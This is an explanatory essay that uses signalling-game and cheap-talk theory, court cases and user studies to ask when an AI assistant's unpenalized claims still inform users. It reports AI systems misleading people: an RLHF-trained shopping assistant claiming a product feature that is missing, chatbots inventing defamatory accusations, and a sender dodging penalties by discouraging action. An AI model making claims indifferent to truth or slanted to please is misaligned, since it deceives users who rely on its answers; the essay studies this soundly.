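# When unpenalized claims from AI systems remain informative to users

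## What it means for a claim to carry information

AI assistants answer factual questions fluently and confidently, and often nobody penalizes them for wrong answers. Whether users can still learn from these answers is a question about communication between a party that knows something and a party that has to act. Philosophers and economists have studied this kind of communication since the late 1960s, mostly with small mathematical models in which the speaker may have its own reasons for saying one thing rather than another. Because these models assume little about the speaker's mind, they apply to software with few changes.

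Suppose a user has a hydrangea. Some kinds flower on new growth and can be cut back in autumn without losing flowers. Others carry next summer's buds on their old stems, and an autumn cut removes them. The user describes the plant to an assistant and asks which kind it is. The assistant replies that it flowers on new growth, so pruning now is safe. Nobody will ever check this answer, because the user owns no gardening book, will ask nobody else, and will probably blame the frost if the plant fails to flower next year. How far should the user believe it?

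### Belief and the likelihood ratio

In the vocabulary of these models the assistant is the *sender*, the party that makes a claim, and the user is the *receiver*, the party that acts on it. The *state* is the fact that the user wants to know, here whether the plant flowers on new growth. The user starts with a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and *Bayes' rule* gives the belief that the user should hold after hearing the claim. Write p for the probability before the answer (the prior), h for the rate at which the assistant asserts the claim when it is true, and f for the rate at which it asserts the claim when it is false. Then

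$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose a user's prior belief that a plant is safe (p) is 0.5, and the assistant says "safe" for 95% of safe plants (h) and 20% of unsafe ones (f). Out of 100 plants of each kind, it calls 115 safe, and 95 of those really are. Hearing "safe" therefore raises the user's belief from 0.5 to about 0.83. If f were 95% instead, the assistant would call 95 plants of each kind safe, so its claim would carry no information and the user's belief would stay at 0.5.

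The rule is simpler in odds. The odds after the claim equal the odds before it multiplied by h/f. This *likelihood ratio* is 4.75 in the first case and 1 in the second. A claim is *informative* when the ratio differs from 1, which means the sender makes the claim more often in some states than in others. A claim with a ratio below 1 is also informative. If an assistant said "safe" mostly about plants that were not safe, a user who knew this would treat the claim as a reason not to prune.

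Overall accuracy does not reveal the ratio. If nine in ten hydrangeas are safe to prune, an assistant that calls every one safe is right 90% of the time, but its answers don't help users tell which ones are safe. *GeoContext* (2026), a test of how AI models that interpret images handle claims about location, rejects raw accuracy for the same reason, since a model that answers no to everything gets every false claim right. The test instead measures how often a model answers yes to true claims and how often it answers yes to decoys.

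### Informative and useful claims

A change of belief helps the user only if it changes what the user does. Suppose that pruning a safe plant gains 1 (a chore saved in spring), pruning the wrong kind loses 3 (a summer without flowers), and leaving the plant alone gives 0. At belief x, pruning yields x − 3(1 − x) on average, which is positive only when x is above 0.75. With f at 20%, belief rises to 0.83 and the user prunes. With f at 40%, belief reaches only about 0.70. The claim is still informative, but the user leaves the plant alone, as they would have without an answer. A *useful* claim is an informative claim that moves belief far enough to improve the decision. To this user, the assistant with f at 20% is worth 0.175 per question (0.475 gained from correct cuts, less 0.30 lost on wrong ones), and the assistant with f at 40% is worth 0.

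For a gain G and a loss L, the user should act on the claim when

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{L}{G}.$$

In the example the bar is 3, and the claim stops being useful once f passes about 32%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, sets a threshold of the same form for a reviewer who must decide whether to correct a statement. It describes over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. The bar also depends on what the user already thinks. A user who started at 0.7 would need a ratio of only 1.3, so the assistant with the 40% rate would be good enough.

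Measured rates can fall on either side of such a bar. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, gave an AI shopping assistant a table of product features and varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted. Llama-3-8b, a small open model, claimed the feature was there in 87.5% of cases where it was and 11.8% of cases where it was missing, a ratio of 7.4. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people rate highly, the rates were 97.8% and 67.9%, a ratio of 1.4. For illustration, a user who started with a belief of 0.5 that the product had the feature would reach 0.88 after the first model's claim and 0.59 after the second's. At the hydrangea's stakes, both claims are informative, but only the first is useful.

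The same figures contain a less obvious result. When the model did say that the feature was missing, the statement remained strong evidence: it was about 17 times as likely when true as when false before RLHF, and about 21 times after. The model simply said it much less often, in 25.8% of the cases where it was true, down from 61.9%. Training had damaged the good news and left the bad news credible. (A second language model classified the claims, so all these rates include some errors of its own.)

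### Unpenalized claims

A claim is *unpenalized* if, given what the user does, the sender's payoff does not depend on whether the claim was true. We can test this by comparing two cases in which the user makes the same cut to the same plant, once after the assistant said "safe" and once after it said "not safe". If the sender is equally well off in both, the falsehood itself is not penalized. The payoff has to include later effects, such as customers who find out and leave.

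*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines *cheap talk* as communication in which neither side's payoff depends directly on the message. The term usually also means that the message binds nobody and that nobody can verify it. Sobel contrasts this with a case in which the sender loses an amount K for any false statement, where K is so large that no sender would choose to make one.

An unpenalized sender can still have reason to tell the truth. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call the opposite conclusion a verbal confusion. Talk does not affect payoffs directly, but it changes what listeners do, and their actions affect payoffs. A misinformed listener acts badly, which also hurts the speaker if their interests are close enough. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) includes a game at the opposite extreme, between a seller, Alice,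 who knows whether her product is good, and a buyer, Bob. Alice's claims are also unpenalized, but she earns 1 if Bob buys, whatever the quality, so she has no stake in whether he chooses correctly.

### Error, lie and indifference

Claims can be false for different reasons. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a paranoid referee who believes in a bribe that never took place and makes his call accordingly. He is honest, because he reports what he believes, but his call is not truthful. This kind of falsehood is *error*, which can come from missing evidence or, as with the referee, from misreading the available evidence.

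According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted definition of a *lie* is a statement that the speaker does not believe but intends someone else to believe. Sobel's definition does not require that intention. He counts a message as a lie when its accepted meaning rules out the state that the sender has observed. This definition is easier to apply to software because it requires a judgment about what the model has registered, but not about its motives.

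The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called the third origin, *indifference* to truth, "bullshit". *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) models it as a sender who does not know the state and whose preferences do not depend on it. A receiver who is certain of facing such a sender can learn nothing. The shopping assistant differs because it often had the answer in its table. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's internal belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and defined a Bullshit Index as 1 minus the absolute correlation between belief and claim. The index is near 0 for an honest but mistaken model and for a consistent liar, whose claims are the opposite of its beliefs. It is near 1 only for a model whose claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, and the researchers concluded that the model had mainly lost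 its commitment to reporting the truth, rather than become confused about it.

For a user judging a single answer, it makes no difference whether false claims come from ignorance or design. Bayes' rule uses only h and f, so a false-assertion rate of 20% has the same effect on belief either way. A perfectly consistent liar would even reveal everything to a user who knew the habit. The origin of false claims matters for predicting how the rates will change. Better knowledge reduces error, while lies are concentrated where a false belief would benefit the sender. Greater access to knowledge does not help when the sender is indifferent to the truth, since the uninformed sender in *Bayesian Bullshit* would gain nothing by learning the state.

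Srivastava and colleagues find that whether bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lying, as Frankfurt held, depends on what the bullshitter wants the receiver to do. In their model, the receiver does not know whether the sender is informed or is a bullshitter, who is uninformed and indifferent to the truth. An informed sender wants the receiver's action to be somewhat too high. If the bullshitter also wants a high action, the receiver is worse off than if the sender were always informed. If the bullshitter wants a low action, the receiver can be better off, because the informed sender then answers more informatively.

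### Signalling games and babbling

The philosopher David Lewis showed in *Convention* (1969) how messages can carry full information even when sending them carries no penalty. In his *signalling game*, the sender sees the state and picks a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Both want the act that suits the state. Egre and Roy point out in an essay on the book that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel later developed a model close to Lewis's concerns.

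Suppose that the assistant's payoff equals the user's. The assistant says "safe" exactly when the plant is safe, and the user prunes exactly when the assistant says "safe". If the plant is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, each side earns 0.5 on average. If the assistant misreported, the user would make the wrong choice and both would earn less. If the user stopped listening, the user could do no better than never pruning, which earns 0. The original behaviour is therefore part of an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies and beliefs in which neither side gains by changing its own behaviour alone. The user learns from the claim whether the plant is safe, even though the assistant faces no penalty for a false claim.

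The same game has another equilibrium, in which the assistant calls every plant safe and the user never prunes. Game theorists call it *pooling* because the sender gives the same signal in every state. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, since the user ignores whatever the assistant says, and pruning at even odds loses 1 on average. Both earn 0 when they could have earned 0.5. An equilibrium is called *babbling* if messages do not depend on the state and the receiver ignores them. Farrell and Rabin stress that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, however closely the players' interests align.

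They also think it absurd to expect babbling between parties who share a language and an interest. The mathematics does not tie words to their usual meanings. Sobel proves that swapping the messages in any cheap-talk equilibrium yields another equilibrium, so "not safe" could mean "safe". But people start from the usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Language models also start from the usual meanings. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes a model trained on text as inheriting the products of human testimony without the standing of a speaker who takes responsibility. A user and an assistant therefore don't need to invent a code, and the remaining doubts are about knowledge and incentives.

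Alice the seller's incentives are enough to make her messages uninformative. If one message led to more sales than another, she would send it whatever the quality, and Bob would learn nothing from it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, lists the sender who always wants the receiver to take the same action among the cases in which every equilibrium is uninformative. Senders whose interests partly match the receiver's fall between Alice and the helpful assistant, and their equilibrium messages can be truthful but vague.

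### Who the sender is

The sender called "the assistant" could be either the trained model, which produces the words, or the *provider*, the company that trains or deploys the model and earns money from its use. Philosophers disagree about whether either of them asserts anything. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) discuss the proposal that a chatbot speaks as a proxy, like a child whose father sends her to buy flour and answers for what she says. They doubt that anyone fills the father's role so clearly in chatbot conversations. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also rejects the proxy view and concludes that responsibility seems to fall on the chatbot itself, so if machines speak at all, we would need a broader notion of responsibility. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), a chatbot cannot legally be a speaker, so responsibility for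 harm caused by its words falls to the user or the company. But OpenAI has argued in a defamation case that it is not responsible for its chatbot's statements.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert only if the agents it deals with can sanction it, and they conclude that current language models fail this test. They give the example of a thermometer that has a complaint button and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. Its readings respond to criticism, but losing credibility is not bad *for* the thermometer.

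The thermometer is still informative, which is much of what matters to the user. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that the attitudes behind an assertion may play no part in how hearers gain knowledge from it. Passengers learn the same thing from an airport loudspeaker whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement. The rates h and f are properties of the model's *policy*, its rule for what to answer in each situation, and don't depend on who bears responsibility for the answers.

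The sender's identity matters more for equilibrium reasoning, which assumes that the sender would switch to any message with a higher payoff. A model need not calculate like this. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an online essay on signalling games, offers a mechanical reading in which behaviour that earns more reward happens more often. The essay's example is a predatory firefly that evolves to copy its prey's mating flash without intending to deceive. On this reading, the model's payoff is whatever training reinforced, and the provider's interests matter because the provider chooses what to reinforce and which models to keep. An equilibrium is then a policy that further training against the same users would leave unchanged. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) give this some support in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, where they prove that, for a restricted class of these games,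 repeated best responses by the two sides lead to an informative equilibrium.

A language model's claims can be informative even when its behaviour is not an equilibrium. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) showed eight language models a number between 0 and 1 and told them they would do best if the receiver's estimate was too high by a given amount b, the sender's *bias*. In equilibrium their messages would have been vague, but the models typically announced the number plus b. With b at 0.12, for example, a true value of 0.40 became 0.52. A receiver who knows this pattern can subtract 0.12 to recover the true value. This is not an equilibrium, because a sender pursuing its payoff against such a receiver would exaggerate further. But as Hasani Balyani and colleagues note, the best response to *any* fixed answering policy is the Bayesian estimate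 given the message, so a user can learn from these models as long as their policy does not change.

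## Which penalties false AI claims face

The hydrangea answer costs its sender nothing, because the user will blame the frost. Other false answers have cost companies legal fees, court orders and, in at least one case, a payment to the customer. How much a sender should expect to lose by a false claim depends on the chance that somebody catches it and on what follows:

$$\text{expected penalty} = d\,S.$$

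Here S is the *sanction*, everything the sender loses once somebody has caught the claim, such as damages, legal costs or a lost customer. The detection rate d is the chance that somebody notices the falsehood and traces it to the model or its provider. Detection leads to a sanction only if it reaches a person who can do something about it, so it helps to write d as a product of three chances:

$$d = n \times t \times a.$$

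The expected penalty for a false claim is dS, where S is the sanction and d is the product of three chances. The first, n, is the chance that someone notices the error. The second, t, is the chance that whoever notices it traces it to the model or provider. The third, a, is the chance that this person can then act, for example by suing or switching providers. If a false claim brings the sender a gain g, the penalty deters it only when dS is greater than g. For illustration, if n and t are both 0.5 and a is 0.1, then d is 0.025, and the sanction would have to be more than 40 times the gain. If any of the three chances is zero, the expected penalty is also zero, however severe the law is.

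### Lawsuits in the United States

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, even though a reader had noticed ChatGPT's error and knew where it came from. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued for defamation and lost on three separate grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out these grounds and quotes the order at length.

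First, the court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors, knew from experience that ChatGPT makes things up, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false. Second, the court found that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent things, but the court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, no matter how much care it took. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice" (roughly, that OpenAI knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was), and the court pointed to OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. Third, Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damage.

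The first and third grounds make it hard for defamation law to discipline AI claims. If the reader catches the error, nobody's reputation suffers, so there is no sanction. If the reader believes it, the victim is harmed, but the reader has no reason to tell the victim that anything is wrong. A false claim that users are likely to detect therefore tends not to carry a high sanction.

Later American cases have gone further than Walters, though none has yet produced a finding of liability. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused on July 24 to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says that Google's chatbot Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him and linked him to a white supremacist. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Starbuck also alleges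 that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, which he says he learned from the chatbot itself. Judge Meghan Adams declined to reject that theory before the parties had exchanged evidence, and no court has yet tested the chatbot's claim.

In Illinois, a federal judge let part of a similar suit against Google proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint that the plaintiff, James Keene, filed in October. He alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, contained the claim that he was serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia for it, although the Wikipedia article did not include that claim. He also alleges that such statements continued long after he told Google they were wrong. He has not yet proved these allegations.

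The solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in Minnesota, alleging that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back on January 9, 2026 because Google had acted too late. The order did not address defamation. The Taiwanese outlet 報新聞 reviewed this case and four other disputes in *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026) and found no award of damages in any of them as of mid-November 2026. One of them, between Starbuck and Meta, had ended in a settlement. They did not publish the amount, but they announced that Starbuck would advise Meta on political bias and invented statements in its AI.

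Another of the five shows how a low value of a can cancel the other two factors. ChatGPT said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been convicted of taking part in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Hood found the error, knew its source and threatened to sue, but dropped the matter mainly because of the cost. OpenAI changed what newer versions of ChatGPT said about him, so his complaint had some effect even without a sanction.

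### The German rulings

German courts have been quicker to hold the provider responsible. On May 28, 2026, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim order against Google on behalf of two publishers. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam". That search produced an AI Overview that began by confirming the suspicion, then listed the supposed tricks and advised victims. The text had mixed up the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection.

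German law treats an ordinary search engine as an *indirect* interferer, which has to act only after somebody points out an obvious violation. *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood in the Munich case as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual. The court held Google *directly* liable because the overview was Google's own statement. The system had evaluated the search results, arranged them in its own structure and added assertions that appeared in none of them, and only Google could influence how it worked. The publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault.

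The sanction was narrow, however. The order forbids Google from repeating the statements and allows a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google also had to pay 80% of the court costs and of the publishers' lawyers' fees. The order included no damages for the text Google had already shown, and Google has announced an appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

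The regional court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning on September 24, 2026. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in full text, had attributed another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to a doctor. The doctor learned of it from a colleague on August 28 and wrote to Google the same day. Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter in September also failed. The court remarked that Google could easily have checked the answer, since its own AI would have detected the error if given the doctor's objections.

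In both cases Google had received a warning and made no correction. The Munich judges considered whether a duty to check might arise only after such a warning, but did not need to decide because the publishers had complained twice. A provider therefore risks most when it leaves a reported falsehood in place. Once a court has issued an order, d and S are both high for that statement, because the claimant is watching and each repetition can bring a fine. They remain as low as before for false statements about people who have never complained, unless the threat of further orders leads the provider to check its answers in general.

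These laws also protect the person or company that a statement names. A user who pruned the wrong hydrangea could not use any of them, and most questions people ask an assistant are not about anyone's reputation. The best-known case that a misinformed user won is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but there was no such policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

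All three chances were unusually high for Moffatt. He was bound to notice the error when Air Canada refused the discount, the chatbot belonged to the airline, and he could take his claim to a tribunal. Air Canada was also liable for a chatbot it had deployed to speak about its own fares. The developer of a general assistant that gave the same wrong answer would have had no fare to refund.

### Disclaimers

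Providers reduce S further by warning users that answers may be wrong. These warnings mattered in *Walters*, and Eric Goldman's blog points out that if they are enough to defeat a defamation claim, such lawsuits are pointless. In *AI one year on*, a lawyer's review of the case, Tedone (2026) doubts that the reasoning will last. She argues that the more people trust AI systems, the more they will take the output as fact despite disclaimers, and the harder it will be to argue that no reasonable user would believe it.

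The Munich court gave disclaimers less weight. Google had argued that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check it against the links. The judges replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would refute it. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which must be accurate on its own because many people read nothing else. This overview also contained no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everybody distrusted AI Overviews and checked every link.

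Providers of AI assistants generally earn money when people rely on the answers, but use disclaimers to warn against doing so. A more basic weakness for users is that a standing disclaimer accompanies true and false answers alike, so its likelihood ratio is 1. At most, it corrects a user's overly high opinion of the system as a whole.

### How well users notice errors

Without a lawsuit, detecting a false claim depends mostly on the user. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge an answer from its wording alone. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a language model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions from academic and professional fields, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2,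 and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60.

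To see what such a score means for detection, suppose that a user simply sorts answers into two piles, trusted and doubted. With ties counted as half, an AUC of 0.59 then means that the user doubts wrong answers 18 percentage points more often than right ones. A user who doubted 30% of the right answers, for instance, would doubt 48% of the wrong ones. If this user looked up every doubted answer, they would still miss more than half of the errors. If they complained without looking anything up, 30% of true claims would draw a complaint as well, and the sender would avoid only 18% of the sanction by telling the truth. (These figures are an illustration and assume that every complaint leads to a sanction.)

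Participants did no better than the model when they acted on their doubts. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose at each step. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then simulated a model whose wording honestly reflects its confidence, by keeping only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were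 better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Such a phrase is informative because, unlike a standing disclaimer, it varies with the chance of error.

UC Irvine (2025) summarized the study as showing that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models, but Steyvers and colleagues attribute the miscalibration mainly to overconfidence only for the multiple-choice questions. The test was also harder than everyday use because the researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Current models are far stronger than the three in the study. Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors are not necessarily easier to spot.

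The study doesn't measure how often people look answers up (the checking rate q), because participants in the trivia experiments were told not to. Techdirt cites a 2025 Pew Research Center finding that people click on fewer links when an AI summary appears, which is one sign that q is low in ordinary use. Riehl settled the matter within 90 minutes, but he was a journalist who sat on the foundation's board and already found the accusation odd. Few users know that much about the subject of their question, because people who do seldom need to ask.

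### Which claims are likely to be caught

Events can also expose errors in claims that nobody checked, but much more reliably for some kinds of claim than for others. The table uses invented values to illustrate how widely the results can differ. Its last column gives the sanction needed to offset a gain of 1 from a false claim.

| False claim | n (noticed) | t (traced) | a (able to act) | d | Sanction needed |
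|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that crashes when run | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| "The restaurant is open tonight" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 9 |
| Poor medical or legal advice | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0045 | 222 |

When an assistant's code crashes, the user sees the error within seconds, while they still have the assistant open and can complain or switch to another. If the code runs but calculates the wrong tax, the error usually takes much longer to notice.

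Whether users detect an error about opening hours depends on its direction. If the assistant wrongly says a restaurant is open, a user who goes there will find the door locked, though they may blame the restaurant for changing its hours. If the assistant wrongly says it is closed, the user stays at home and never finds out. Likewise, a false "safe" about the hydrangea leaves a plant without flowers as evidence, while a false "not safe" leaves none. If penalties follow only from errors people notice, a sender can avoid them by discouraging action, which makes its warnings less informative.

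Medical and legal advice is hardest to judge because the user sees only one outcome. A patient who follows poor advice and recovers might have recovered sooner with better advice, and one who gets worse cannot tell whether the illness or the advice was to blame. A tenant who accepts a small settlement on an assistant's advice does not learn what a court would have awarded. The harm can be far greater than a wasted trip to a restaurant, and a court that could establish it might impose a heavy sanction. But at the detection rate in the table, the sender would still be better off making the false claim even if the sanction were 100 times the gain.

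## Cheap talk: how much shared interest is enough

The expected penalty for most false answers is close to zero, so a sender that tells the truth must have some other reason to do so, such as a shared interest in the user's choice. An assistant whose payoff matches the user's can reveal everything, while Alice the seller can reveal nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a sender between these extremes can reveal.

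### A sender with a bias

Suppose the user asks a garden shop's assistant how much fertiliser the hydrangea needs. The state θ is the right amount, from 0 (none) to 1 (a whole sack), and the user starts out thinking every amount equally likely. The assistant knows θ and sends a message, and the user then buys an amount y. The payoffs are

$$\text{user: } -(y-\theta)^2, \qquad \text{assistant: } -(y-\theta-b)^2.$$

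The user's ideal purchase is y = θ and the assistant's is y = θ + b, where b is the bias. Each party's loss grows at an increasing rate as the purchase moves away from that party's ideal.

The size of b depends on how the shop earns its money. For illustration, suppose that the shop makes a profit of r on a whole sack and also bears w times the user's loss, because a customer with a scorched plant may not come back. Its payoff, ry − w(y − θ)², is highest at y = θ + r/(2w), so

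$$b = \frac{r}{2w}.$$

With r at 0.24 and w at 1, the bias is 0.12. If w falls to 0.5, the bias doubles. If w is 0, the shop only wants to sell as much as possible, as in Alice's case.

### Why exact answers unravel

If the bias b is 0.12 and a plant's need θ is 0.40, the assistant would say "0.52" to a user who believed the number as stated and "0.64" to one who subtracted 0.12. No code can keep revealing θ exactly, because the assistant could always send the message for a plant that needs b more.

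Vague answers are more robust. If the only messages are "a little" and "a lot", exaggeration increases the purchase by a large amount, perhaps to more than even the shop wants. Sobel and Crawford proved, under much more general assumptions than the ones used here, that in every equilibrium the sender divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and fixed mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was correct.

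### How many intervals fit

Call the boundaries between intervals c₁, c₂ and so on, with c₀ = 0 and the last one, c_N, equal to 1. A user who knows only that θ lies in a certain interval buys the midpoint, which minimises the expected squared error. At a boundary, the assistant must be indifferent between the messages on either side. If it preferred the higher message there, it would also prefer it for plants that need slightly less, and the boundary would move. The assistant's ideal purchase at the boundary must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

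$$c_j + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c_{j-1}+c_j}{2} + \frac{c_j+c_{j+1}}{2}\right).$$

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

$$c_{j+1}-c_j = (c_j-c_{j-1}) + 4b.$$

Each interval is longer than the last by 4b. If the shortest has length ℓ, the N lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), and this total must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals fit only if

$$2bN(N-1) < 1.$$

With b at 0.12, the left side is 0.48 for two intervals and 1.44 for three, so there can be at most two intervals, with lengths 0.26 and 0.74. The user buys 0.13 after hearing "a little" and 0.63 after hearing "a lot". For a plant that needs exactly 0.26, the shop's ideal purchase is 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both purchases. For a plant that needs 0.20, the ideal is 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so the assistant has no reason to exaggerate.

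If a plant needs 0.30, the assistant says "a lot" and the user buys 0.63, although 0.13 would have been closer to the right amount. The same happens for every plant that needs between 0.26 and 0.38. This counts as deception under Sobel's definition, even though the user fully understands the assistant's strategy, because a different message would have led the user to a better choice.

When the assistant's bias b is 0.04, four intervals fit, with lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The user's average squared error is 0.083 without advice, 0.035 with advice from an assistant whose bias is 0.12, and 0.013 when the bias is 0.04. Once b reaches 0.25, not even two intervals fit, and the assistant's advice gives the user no information. For the shop, advice is therefore informative only if r is less than half of w.

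The intervals are shortest at the bottom, so the assistant is most precise when it recommends buying little. Similarly, the shopping assistant's bad news stayed credible after RLHF.

The equilibrium determines how the assistant sorts plants, but not the words it uses. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey that shares the original paper's title, point out that a sender might claim the highest state whenever the true state is in the top interval. In the example, the assistant would recommend a whole sack for every plant above 0.26. Almost all of these recommendations would be false if taken literally, but a user who knew the habit would still learn that the plant needs more than 0.26.

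### Purchases, subscriptions and time spent

A provider's bias can differ from one question to the next. If an assistant earns a commission on purchases, b is positive when the user asks how much to spend and probably zero when the user asks when to prune a plant. As the commission rises relative to what the provider loses from a bad purchase, the assistant's buying advice becomes coarser, while its pruning advice can remain exact.

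A provider funded by subscriptions earns the same fee whichever fertiliser the user buys, and may lose the fee if the advice is bad. That keeps b small for most questions, but it is larger when the user asks whether the cheaper subscription would be enough, or whether to cancel. A subscription provider also gains from answers that please the user, which creates a different kind of slant because its direction depends on the user's opinions. If the provider earns money from advertising, the relevant action may be how long the user stays. The user should then treat the assistant's claim that another half hour of research would be worthwhile like the shop's "a lot".

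The user's task is harder in these applications than in the model. The model assumes that the user knows b, but few real users know what a provider earns from a recommendation. The model also assumes that the state is a single number that the sender knows exactly. In practice, a recommendation can be wrong because of bias or because the assistant misjudged the plant.

### The theory leaves the outcome open

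Less information may pass than the limit allows. Babbling, in which messages carry no information, is an equilibrium at every level of bias. When b is 0.04, there are also equilibria with two, three and four intervals, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect the one with four.

Crawford and Sobel argued for the equilibrium with the most intervals, because both sides prefer it before the sender learns the state. In every equilibrium of this example, the assistant's average loss is the user's average loss plus b², so reducing the user's average loss reduces the assistant's by the same amount. This makes the equilibrium with the most intervals a natural one to aim for, but it does not rule out babbling.

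Game theorists often eliminate implausible equilibria by restricting what a receiver may infer from an unexpected message. As Blume and colleagues explain, this fails for cheap talk because any equilibrium outcome can arise in an equilibrium where the sender uses every message at least occasionally, so no message is unexpected. Joseph Farrell proposed a test that relies instead on the ordinary meaning of words. Under this test, the user should believe a new statement of the form "θ lies in this range" if the sender would want it believed when θ is in that range and not otherwise. An equilibrium fails the test if such a statement exists.

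Suppose b is 0.12 and the two sides are babbling, so the user always buys 0.5. If the assistant could say "less than 0.173" and be believed, the user would buy 0.087. The assistant prefers this to 0.5 for exactly the plants that need less than 0.173, so the statement is credible and babbling fails the test. The two-interval equilibrium also fails, because "more than 0.593" is credible in the same way. No equilibrium survives, so the test gives no prediction for this case, and experiments are needed to find out how much senders reveal.

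### People reveal more than the theory allows

People in laboratory games usually reveal more than they would in any equilibrium. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that senders revealed less as their bias grew, as predicted, but still more than in the most informative equilibrium. The 2003 version of the study, *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, describes the design. The players were students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, and no two were paired more than once. The sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message about it, and the receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Each player earned more when the action was closer to their own ideal. The table compares correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those in the laboratory.

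| Bias (on the 1–9 scale) | State and message: predicted | State and message: actual | State and action: predicted | State and action: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

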